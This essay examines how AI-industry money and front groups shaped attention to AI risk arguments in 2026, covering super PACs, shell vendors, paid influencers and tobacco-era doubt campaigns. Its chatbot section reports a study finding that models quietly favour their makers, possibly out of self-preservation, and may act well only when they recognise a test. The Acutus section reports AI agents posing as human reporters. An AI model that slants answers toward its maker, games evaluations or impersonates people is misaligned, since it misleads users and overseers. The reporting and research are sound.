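# How industry influence operations shape which AI risk arguments get public attention

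## Public salience and the groups competing for it in AI policy

An industry influence operation is an organised effort by companies, or people working for them, to shift public opinion or policy while hiding its sponsors, structure or purpose. Industries that face regulation have run such campaigns for decades, and AI is a recent case. In 2026, while Congress worked on national AI legislation, two rival networks of political committees spent heavily on the US midterm elections. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that both networks had money from executives at leading AI companies. Public anger over data centres and threatened jobs was rising at the same time. Much of the contest was over which AI risks voters and lawmakers would have in mind when they voted.

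### Salience, soundness and importance

Public salience is the amount of attention that the public and officials give to an issue or an argument. It differs from soundness, which depends on whether an argument's premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and from importance, which is how much harm or benefit is at stake. Salience can change while soundness and importance stay the same. For example, the political science site Good Authority notes that a very hot summer or news of flooding can push crime and health care out of voters' minds, even though nothing about crime or health care has changed.

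One prominent but weak argument about AI is that a machine will wake up, hate people and set out to kill them. Nearly everyone knows it from films. It is weak because it gives no reason why software would come to hate anyone, and the people who most fear extinction from AI do not rely on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction, argues that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could wipe people out on purpose or as a side effect of doing something else. The film version is much easier to dismiss than MIRI's argument. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines MIRI's text alongside a 2023 manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, which associates critics of technology with Frankenstein and the Terminator.

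An argument can also be strong but little heard. Suppose Congress passes a mild AI law and forbids the states to go further. People in a state with a stricter law would then have less protection than before. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has warned of this outcome. The reasoning is almost airtight, though it leaves open whether uniform rules would be worth the loss. Most people who do not follow legislation have probably not heard the argument. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that when advocacy organisations wrote to a group of Democrats in April 2026, the worries they attributed to Americans were rising costs, harm to children, jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power in a few companies.

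Salience is hard to measure. Pollsters usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) compared responses to that question with responses to one about the most important issue and found them very similar. Both mostly tracked how bad people thought conditions were, which is not the same as how much they cared. A low ranking for AI in such a poll could mean that people are indifferent to it or that other things seem to be going worse.

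### Agenda-setting and framing

Agenda-setting is the process by which the emphasis news media place on issues shapes how important audiences think those issues are. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea and gave it its first real test in a 1972 paper, which Weiss summarises in *Agenda-Setting Theory* (2009). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which two or three things the government should concentrate on. They also measured how much space, time and prominence each topic received in the newspapers, magazines and broadcasts those voters used. The voters' ranking of issues matched the media's almost perfectly. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs later counted more than 300 published studies of the effect, and most comparisons between media and public rankings found correlations of 0.5 or better.

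Matching rankings do not show whether coverage drives public priorities, since editors may follow their readers. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) tested the effect of coverage by editing the news. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, came in over several days to watch what they took to be the previous evening's broadcast. For 13 of them, the researchers had spliced in eighteen minutes of real stories about weaknesses in American defence; another 15 saw no defence stories. The first group's ranking of defence rose from sixth to second among eight national problems over the week, while the control group's ranking held steady. A follow-up experiment moved pollution from fifth to second but failed to move inflation, which participants had already scored at 18.5 out of 20. The groups were tiny,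 and participants answered the final questionnaire a day after the last broadcast, so the result shows that coverage can raise salience but not how long the rise lasts.

News coverage has a limited effect on what the public considers important. McCombs gives the example of the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, which filled the news for months, though most Americans still refused to judge the president's performance by it. The effect is strongest among people who think a topic matters and feel unsure about it. In one set of figures from McCombs, the correlation with newspaper coverage was 0.68 for them and 0.29 for people who felt little need for guidance. AI is probably more likely than most political subjects to seem important and leave people unsure. Weiss notes research showing that politicians and public relations practitioners also help shape the media's agenda. A company can therefore change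 what voters worry about by supplying reporters with stories, without persuading voters directly.

Framing concerns how people understand an issue once they are paying attention to it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same option was worded as "400 people will die", 22 percent chose it. Entman adds that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. In AI policy, opponents of state AI laws commonly define the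 problem as losing to China, blame a patchwork of state rules and propose a single national law as the remedy. This frame leaves out the harms that the state laws address. A frame built around reckless companies, in turn, leaves out the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules.

### Lobbying, advocacy and influence operations

In open lobbying, a company or its known agents press officials for a policy in the company's own name. In open advocacy, a group argues its case in public and anyone can find out who is speaking and who pays. Neither is an influence operation, however big the budget or bad the argument. Three questions mark the line, and one yes is enough to cross it:

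- Is the sponsor hidden? An advertisement from a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret raises this question.
- Is the coordination hidden? Here many voices seem to have reached the same view separately while one organiser writes the script. doc.surf's *Leading the Future*, a reposted wiki article, relays a May 2026 report in Wired that an industry-backed group paid TikTok and Instagram influencers $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a national security threat.
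- Is the speaker's identity false? The same article describes an April 2026 investigation by the outlet Model Republic, which alleged that an automated news site used AI agents posing as human journalists to request interviews. A false identity usually hides the purpose of the contact too.

The questions are better applied to particular acts than to whole organisations, because one network can act in both ways. A super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, must disclose its donors, while a "dark money" group, such as a nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, does not have to. Each of the two rival AI networks includes both types of group.

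Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) uses "influence operation" more loosely, to cover all of the industry's election giving, which it also describes as "an open effort" to elect friendly candidates. The group wants tighter rules on political money, and secrecy is only part of its complaint. Secrecy matters more when people are judging arguments, because they can discount a message if they know who paid for it. But a hidden sponsor does not make a message false, and many people make bad arguments under their own names.

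### The risk arguments that compete for attention

Seven families of argument take up most of the AI risk debate.

- Loss of control and extinction: systems more capable than people could escape human direction and, at worst, kill everyone. MIRI presses this hardest and wants governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly under international agreement.
- Misuse: people could use AI for cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or deepfakes. AI safety groups tend to press the catastrophic end of this family, and consumer groups the deepfakes.
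- Jobs: AI could replace workers or push down their pay. Watchdogs and many voters press it. The industry's political groups answer that the right national law would create American jobs.
- Harm to children: chatbots and other AI products could manipulate minors or expose them to harmful material. Advocacy organisations press it, and few political groups oppose them openly.
- Bias and surveillance: automated systems can discriminate in housing or health care and make it easier to watch people. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which puts marginalised communities at the centre of its work, presses this case. So does the consumer group Public Citizen, for which Branch, in *Stop AI Preemption*, warned that a ban on state AI laws would remove protections against both.
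- Environmental cost: data centres use electricity and water. Local residents are the main force here. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their area, chiefly over the environment and quality of life. Some officials have taken it up as well: Office of Senator Warner's *A Framework for America’s AI Future* (2026) would make prospective data centres report their expected electricity and water use at least 180 days before opening.
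- Losing a race with China: in this family the danger lies in building AI too slowly. Investors and the industry's political groups press it, usually as a reason for light regulation.

All seven could be true at once. They compete because news space and legislative time are limited, and because they point to different remedies. For example, a ban on biased hiring software and a treaty to prevent extinction from superintelligence would each leave the other problem unaddressed.

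Oldenburg and Papyshev sort the debate into three camps: people who fear extinction, "accelerationists" who want AI built faster, and critical scholars who study present harms. They used one manifesto to represent each camp, which sharpens the contrasts, but the divisions in campaign politics are less clear. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*, a guide to the main spenders, describes AI safety and transparency groups as warning about jobs, children and the environment, but doesn't include extinction in that description. A group may campaign on a different risk from the one that most worries its founders.

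### The main political groups and what they want

Leading the Future is a super PAC that favours rapid AI development under light, national rules. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that firm's founders, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife. When the PAC launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back.

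Build American AI is its dark-money advocacy arm. The group runs issue ads and mainly advocates federal regulation in place of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

Public First Action leads the rival network. It is run by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, and partly funded by Anthropic. According to the encyclopedia entry *Public First Action*, it backs candidates who favour AI safeguards and wants export controls on advanced chips and more transparency from leading AI companies. Its support for chip controls shows that concern about China extends beyond the accelerationists.

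Meta funds its own super PACs. One of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, exists to fight state AI bills that Meta considers onerous.

Groups outside the two networks also press Congress. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate power in general, including in AI. Testifying to a House committee on its behalf, Branch (2025) listed inequality, abusive working conditions and the use of AI in warfare among the harms the group had warned of. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks for legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a stronger federal centre for AI standards.

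The rival networks are closer on policy than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), based on interviews with leaders on each side, found that both support some safeguards and want to protect children online. They differ most over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Leading the Future wants one national framework. Public First Action has fought attempts to override the states, although Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach". ARI's *Our Priorities* also opposes preemption until strong federal guardrails exist.

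New York's RAISE Act is a state law on advanced AI. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, championed an early version with heavier penalties and reporting duties, but Governor Kathy Hochul pressed lawmakers to soften it before she signed it. Leading the Future then supported the finished law, and Josh Vlasto, who co-leads the group, cites that support as proof that it does not oppose state laws as such. The group still spent millions to defeat Bores when he ran for Congress, in large part because he had pushed for the tougher version.

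The debate in Congress is now about what federal rules should accompany limits on state AI laws. A 2025 House budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and Branch objected that it put nothing in their place. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would bar state laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years and require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators were discussing a broader deal that would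 preempt state AI laws, impose a legal duty of care on AI firms, and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models.

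## How front groups, paid voices and synthetic news hide a sponsor

A sponsor that wants to stay out of sight pays someone else to speak. The money usually passes through several hands before a voter sees anything, and the public loses some information at each step. An imaginary company that wants to defeat a state AI law could proceed like this:

1. The company gives money to a dark-money nonprofit called, say, Parents for Safe Innovation, which keeps the company's name secret. Even a super PAC would hide the name from most people, since few who see an ad look up the donors.
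2. The nonprofit hires a consulting firm, which hires smaller firms to make videos, run polls or find speakers. The public may never learn who did the work. The nonprofit can also say later that it had no idea what its contractors were doing.
3. The consulting firm pays an influencer, recruits a local charity or sets up a news site. These messengers may not know who is paying either.
4. A mother scrolling through TikTok sees another mother worrying that the state will ban her child's tutoring app.

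People rightly discount a message when they can see that the speaker profits from it. Suppose an independent expert would endorse a good bill 60 percent of the time and a bad bill 20 percent of the time. The expert's endorsement is useful evidence because it is three times as likely if the bill is good than if it is bad. A company that stands to profit would endorse the bill either way, so its endorsement is no evidence that the bill is good. If the company secretly pays the expert, the audience will mistake a worthless endorsement for useful evidence. Hidden coordination makes the error bigger. Three independent experts are 27 times as likely to all endorse the bill if it is good than if it is bad (3 × 3 × 3), but three experts reading from one company's script provide no more evidence than the company's own endorsement.

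In a 1951 experiment, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles and changed only the named source. For an article on whether anyone could build an atomic submarine, some students saw the name of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and others saw *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. Across four topics, a net of about 23 percent of readers moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, compared with about 7 percent when they did not. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the claim but no longer connected it with the source. A disclosure in small print may therefore stop protecting people while the message still influences them.

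### Two older cases

In 1993 the tobacco company Philip Morris and the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller set up the National Smokers Alliance to fight smoking restrictions. Philip Morris reportedly put in about $4 million to start it. The alliance presented itself as a movement of ordinary smokers defending their rights, and by 1995 it claimed three million members. John Stauber and Sheldon Rampton wrote that year in *Toxic Sludge Is Good for You* that it used newspaper ads, telemarketing, toll-free phone lines and paid canvassers. Many of the members really did dislike smoking bans, but the campaign had brought them together, while a lawmaker reading their letters would have assumed they had organised themselves.

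Most of the public support for the US broadband industry's 2017 campaign against net neutrality was fabricated. Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic, and the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on whether to repeal them. The New York Attorney General's office concluded in a 2021 report that nearly 18 million were fake. A group funded by the largest broadband companies had spent $4.2 million on a drive that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments. The group's contractors were supposed to sign up real people by offering them gift cards and sweepstakes entries, but nearly all the contractors made up the responses instead, often using the names and addresses of real people who had never heard of the campaign.

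The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew about the fraud, though they thought the companies had missed clear warning signs. Paying contractors by the signature without checking their work was enough to produce it. On the other side, one college student submitted 7.7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality. The industry's campaign differed in having a sponsor with money at stake and a chain of contractors between that sponsor and the fraud.

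### The money behind the two AI networks

Leading the Future is a super PAC, so its donors are on the public record. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, another $50 million from their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman, and $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) also puts the network's funding from the Brockmans, the firm and its founders at $125 million. Courtney Rozen's Reuters article, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (2026), reports only $50 million from the firm and its founders combined, which is hard to reconcile with that total. It also cites a New York Times report that the Brockmans backed out of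 a pledge to give a further $25 million, on which Leading the Future declined to comment.

Leading the Future mostly gives its money to other committees. Koltai, of the investigative outlet Bellingcat, found that it had paid out about $52 million by early November 2026. Of that, $20 million each went to Think Big, a super PAC that backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. The two committees' mission statements are almost identical apart from the name of the party. Axios reported another $3 million for a state-level offshoot, American Mission Florida, in the first quarter of the year.

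Public First Action has a similar pair of committees, but the top of its network is a dark-money nonprofit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) nonprofit |
| Must it name its donors? | Yes | No |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $100 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, at least $40 million |
| Paid to committee backing Democrats | Think Big, $20 million | Jobs and Democracy, $15.4 million |
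| Paid to committee backing Republicans | American Mission, $20 million | Defending Our Values, $7.9 million |

The second network also includes a bipartisan committee, Public First PAC. It received $1 million from Public First Action and has paid out $4.4 million, nearly all of it to the other two committees, so most of its money must have come from other donors.

The public knows about Anthropic's $40 million contribution to Public First Action because Anthropic announced it. Other donors to the group can stay anonymous. The network that favours AI safeguards is therefore more secretive at the top than the Leading the Future network. But Leading the Future also has a dark-money arm, Build American AI, and nobody outside the network knows how much that group has raised or from whom.

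AI companies and a few leading figures in the industry have put over $180 million into super PACs and dark-money groups, according to Campaign Legal Center. Much of the networks' direct spending went to party primaries. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis of election records for The Intercept, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

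### Is OpenAI a sponsor?

Public filings can name a donor without settling who the sponsor is. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no corporate affiliation with the super PAC Leading the Future or with Build American AI, and had not funded or supported either. In a June 2026 post, OpenAI added that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity and that the company does not direct the super PAC or have visibility into its operations.

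Obsolete, a newsletter whose writer is strongly critical of OpenAI, collects evidence on the other side. The Wall Street Journal reported that Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, joined early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policies. Lehane told WIRED that he was not involved in day-to-day decisions, though WIRED's reporter wrote that he had helped set up the group. In June, Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a journalist. OpenAI again denied being one.

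The text message is the only evidence here that contradicts OpenAI's claim about its own money, and Leamer may have been referring loosely to Brockman. Nobody has produced a record of a payment from OpenAI. The evidence that senior people at OpenAI helped start Leading the Future is much stronger. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. If that is right, OpenAI gets some of a sponsor's influence while its staff and customers hear that it is not one.

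### Campaign ads that leave out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against candidates in the midterms. In Utah, Think Big promoted the Democrat Ben McAdams as someone who had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both committees. Public First Action's committees also backed candidates from both parties in Texas, where Defending Our Values ran an ad for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy ran one for the Democrat Colin Allred. None of the four ads mentioned AI.

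Koltai found that ads from both networks often leave out AI altogether, and that they praise or attack Trump depending on the voters they target. Polls show that people in both parties distrust AI, so an ad asking for votes on behalf of the AI industry would probably backfire. Obsolete points out that the cryptocurrency industry had already used this method. Lehane organised a crypto super PAC whose attack ads never mentioned crypto, and Josh Vlasto, who now co-leads Leading the Future, was its main spokesman.

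A viewer of one of these ads can find out who paid for it. Google's public archive of political ads lists the committee, and FEC records connect the committee to its funders. But the viewer can't tell from the ad why the committee cares about the race. Someone in Utah who saw the McAdams ad would reasonably conclude that an anti-Trump group was behind it. Such ads influence candidates, who learn that a position on AI can bring millions of dollars to their side or their opponent's. The ads do nothing directly to persuade the public that an AI risk is large or small.

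### The Delaware companies

Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who pays them. In its May 2026 complaint, Campaign Legal Center accused Think Big and American Mission of getting around this requirement. By then, Think Big had paid $6,499,447 of the $6,715,802 it had spent (96.8 percent) to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid $4,123,003 of its $4,366,188 (94.4 percent) to Summit Ridge Media Group.

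Both companies were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and both list a Nevada mail centre as their address. Campaign Legal Center could find no website for either company and no customers outside the Leading the Future network. Yet the super PACs reported paying the two companies for a wide range of services, which for Lantern included polling, research, television ads, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting.

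The group says in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* that the companies pass the money on to established firms that do the work. Those firms might prefer not to be seen working for the AI industry. Hiding their names also makes it harder to check whether a super PAC is illegally coordinating with a candidate, since the two can coordinate by hiring the same consultants.

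Whether any of this broke the law depends on an FEC opinion from 1983. It allows a committee to report only its main vendor, and not the vendor's own contractors, but the opinion turned on three facts about the vendor:

- It was separate from the committee, with no staff in common.
- It negotiated its contract at arm's length.
- It expected to have other clients.

Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail on every count. It cites earlier cases in which the FEC acted against campaigns that used a vendor to conceal a payment. In one, Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate in Louisiana, paid for automated phone calls through a media company because the firm that made them had ties to the white supremacist David Duke.

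The complaint may fail. In a similar case in 2022, three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss, reasoning that a committee must name a vendor's contractors only if the vendor is a mere conduit. Campaign Legal Center has challenged that dismissal in court. The payments, dates and addresses come from public records. It is a reasonable inference from those records that people in the Leading the Future network set up the companies to hide the real vendors. The practice seems to have continued after the complaint. According to Bot Mutiny, Sledge's October analysis found that more than $30 million had gone through newly created Delaware companies. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

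Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, accuses Leading the Future of concealing its communications and strategy consultants by paying them through a company called Prusik Partners.

None of these arrangements hides the donors. A voter who looks up Think Big can still learn that Andreessen and Brockman money funds it, so the Delaware companies are a much smaller obstacle to judging its ads than an anonymous donor would be.

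### Influencers paid to warn about China

Build American AI's influencer campaign hid its sponsor from viewers. The campaign, run by a marketing agency called SM4, offered $5,000 a video for warnings about Chinese AI. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers internet culture, exposed it in WIRED in May 2026 after someone offered her money to take part. An SM4 employee told her that the aim was to subtly shift public debate so that people would see Chinese AI as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being.

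The campaign first used lifestyle influencers to promote American AI and innovation in general. For the China videos, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, it encouraged influencers to bring up risks to jobs, data privacy and national security. Critics of the American AI industry raise two of these concerns about American companies too.

Lifestyle influencers are useful to a hidden sponsor because nobody expects them to have a position on AI policy. A viewer will probably assume the influencer became worried independently, and several such videos in one week will look like several people becoming worried separately. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, accused the industry's political groups of "running sketchy ads without disclosing the source".

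Lorenz has strong evidence of the offer because she received it herself and the agency running the campaign told her its purpose. It is harder to establish how many influencers took the money and how many people watched. The warning about China may still be true, but the campaign could make it seem more widespread among ordinary Americans than it was, and so draw more attention to it without adding evidence for it.

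### Acutus, a news site without reporters

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation, received an email from a purported reporter named Michael Chen. Chen wanted a comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a publication called The Wire by Acutus, and would accept only written answers. Calvin found no sign that a reporter by that name worked there, so he passed the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was software.

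Acutus had launched on December 29, 2025 and published 94 articles, with no bylines and no named editors. Johnston ran all of them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classed 69 percent as entirely AI-generated, another 28 percent as partly so, and only three articles as human work. Detectors make mistakes, and Pangram's very low rate of false alarms is the company's own claim. But Johnston had better evidence in the code the site sent to every visitor's browser, which included parts of the editors' private control panel. The panel had a button marked "Generate Story Draft", a box for background information for the AI to use, and another for suggested questions "for the AI interviewer to ask". The code also referred to a "reporter agent" that would upload its interviews for review.

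The site had also left its full article database public, including records of how each piece was made. An automated reviewer checked every article for problems such as doubtful quotes. Typically, all the problems it flagged were resolved within 44 seconds of each other, and someone pressed "publish" 10 seconds later. The reviewer's overall verdict on 42 of the 94 articles was still "needs revision".

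At least one real person seems to have given this system an interview. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with what he called a production of independent journalists. Another, more aggressive article criticised John Sherman, a broadcaster who campaigns on AI safety, for comments about people burning down data centres. It reported that Acutus had contacted his video business's clients to ask whether they would keep working with him.

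The evidence that machines wrote nearly everything on Acutus is therefore very strong, but the evidence about who paid for it is weaker, and Johnston presented it as a chain of inferences. Only four posts on X had linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus covered subjects that matter to Novus's clients, and one article quoted Hynes without mentioning any connection. One client named on Novus's website was Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Johnston concluded that Leading the Future might be using Acutus to push its views.

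Each link in this chain is plausible, but a client list does not show what a client paid for. Only about 15 percent of the articles were about AI. More than a third of all the articles read to Johnston like paid advocacy for interests including drug companies, cryptocurrency firms and Republican Senate candidates. This mix looks more like a service for many customers than a project of the AI industry. Johnston is also not neutral, since he says an anonymous account tied to the same political network had been attacking him personally.

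Leading the Future's reply strengthened the connection by confirming that one of its contractors had used Acutus. The group said that it had not known about the site and did not use it, but that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's contract. It is still unclear whether anyone at the super PAC knew or approved. Obsolete goes further than this evidence allows when it says Johnston caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI journalists to smear critics. Johnston's original article did not document the payment or its purpose.

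By August 2026 Acutus had published nothing since Johnston's article. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* called it a "dismal failure" that had attracted almost no readers. That is probably right about human readers, but Acutus also offered its articles free to other publishers, and Johnston found files on the site that invited AI systems to read it. Its operators may have hoped to reach people through other outlets or chatbots' answers. They don't seem to have reached many people either way, but automated sites are cheap enough that others can easily try. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, now tracks more than 3,700 AI-generated spam news sites, up from 277 in June 2023.

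### The child-safety coalition

OpenAI's support for a child-safety group in California shows how a sponsor can appear in the public record and still surprise the people it works with. In late 2025, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology, were promoting rival ballot measures on children's use of AI. On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI had merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act would require companies to use age-estimation technology, ban advertising aimed at children and give parents more control.

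A political committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then sought support from child-safety organisations. In April, the San Francisco Standard reported that several of them had not known OpenAI was paying for it. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that the discovery left "a very grimy feeling", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Futurism's *Open Secrets* calls the coalition a front group and reports that lawyers working for OpenAI founded it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* reports that the coalition left OpenAI's role out of its outreach and public materials. The $10 million figure comes from The Wall Street Journal.

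The word "secret" in some of these headlines is too strong. OpenAI had publicly backed the measure in January. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form filed that month with California's election authorities, lists the committee under an official name that includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Anyone who looked up the committee could have learned that OpenAI sponsored it.

But a small charity that receives a friendly email about protecting children has little reason to search state filings before signing on. The coalition needed the charities because their names carry more weight with lawmakers and parents than OpenAI's. If the charities had known the sponsor, they would have had to decide whether to support a leading AI company's preferred version of a child-safety law, rather than just whether to support such a law. They might have signed anyway, since the act contained real protections.

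### Do chatbots protect their makers?

A chatbot's maker is usually obvious from its name, so the sponsor isn't hidden in the ordinary sense, but the maker's interests could still affect the answers in ways users wouldn't notice. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether chatbots play down their own companies' controversies.

The researchers gathered 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from The New York Times and the technology forum Hacker News. They then had 21 models, three from each company, discuss the stories in response to 25 prompts, such as a request to assess how a story reflected on the company's chief executive. Other AI models, which were not told which model had written each answer, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on how favourable they were to the company.

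A simple average of the scores would be misleading, because some scandals are worse than others and some chatbots are kinder about everything. Finke and Casper dealt with this by splitting each score into parts:

score = average + model + story + judge + prompt + θ × (own company or not) + error

The term θ, called partiality, measures how much more favorably a company's models treat that company's own scandals after everything else is accounted for. For example, θ is zero if Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, treats every company favorably, and positive if it does so only for xAI. Its maximum is 1.

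Models from four companies favoured their makers, with estimates of 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for the Chinese company DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. When Finke and Casper shuffled the data at random a million times, gaps like these appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 shuffles for each of the four. The estimates for Alibaba, Meta and Google were too close to zero to count as bias for or against the company.

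The effects are modest, at roughly 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale for xAI and about 0.15 for OpenAI. One of the most favourable answers in the study concerned a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 called this "a service quality issue, not a trust-breaking one" and advised the user to keep the subscription. A sensible friend might give the same advice, and the favouritism shows up only across thousands of answers, so an individual user has almost no chance of spotting it.

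Finke and Casper's experiment could not show why the favouritism happens. A company might deliberately train its models to protect its reputation. In its published guidelines, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid causing the company reputational harm, but also not to privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users. The favouritism could also be an accident, for example if a company trains its models on staff documents that praise the company. Or a model might develop the tendency without being trained to, because protecting its maker helps preserve the model. Only deliberate training would make this an influence operation. The results for Google and Meta suggest that a company can build a chatbot without the problem.

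The newest models from all four companies were less partial than the older ones. That may be progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test and behaving well in it. Some of the numbers also rest on few stories, particularly those for DeepSeek and Alibaba. Calvin, who received the Acutus email, gave feedback on the project, so it has some connection to the industry's critics. But Finke and Casper published their hypotheses and methods before running the main tests, which left them little room to steer the result. Their finding also counts against Anthropic, the main known funder of the pro-safeguards network. They advise journalists and researchers who use chatbots on political subjects to consult models from more than one company, or to avoid using them for this work.

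## How doubt about a risk is manufactured

Manufacturing doubt means deliberately making evidence of harm look weaker or more disputed than it is. A company that does this doesn't need to persuade anyone that its product is safe, because waiting for an answer seems reasonable to lawmakers who think scientists still disagree. Tobacco companies did this for about half a century. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release millions of internal documents, so historians can compare what the companies said in public with what they said in private.

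### The tobacco record

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar had developed malignant tumours. The heads of six US tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, and in December 1953 they agreed to respond to the findings with scientific research of their own.

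Drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes how tobacco companies set up a Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a prominent geneticist. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favourable research and questioned the rest. The companies' own researchers had already found links between smoking and disease. A tobacco executive later described the aim in a memo: "Doubt is our product" (quoted in American Educator's *Mercenary Science*, 2021).

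The companies used the same methods again when evidence appeared that smoke also harms non-smokers. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* traces this second campaign through internal documents. In 1978 a polling firm advised the industry's trade association to develop and publicise medical evidence that passive smoking was harmless, which meant choosing the conclusion before doing the research. Notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London describe a plan to organise teams of scientists around the world "to keep the controversy alive". Lawyers helped select the research projects, and some of the money went to studies of other possible causes of disease, such as stress, genes and low-protein diets. Even sound research of this kind could draw attention away from tobacco.

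Companies sometimes influenced the wording of papers. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes how Philip Morris commissioned a review article whose author at first concluded that secondhand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death. Executives persuaded him to write that its role was "less well established". He disclosed the company's funding but not the extent of its influence on the text. By 2004, other medical papers had cited the review at least 19 times.

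In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero tested whether reviews of the health effects of passive smoking reached different conclusions when their authors had ties to the tobacco industry. They collected 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. Of the reviews by authors with such ties, 94 percent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the others.

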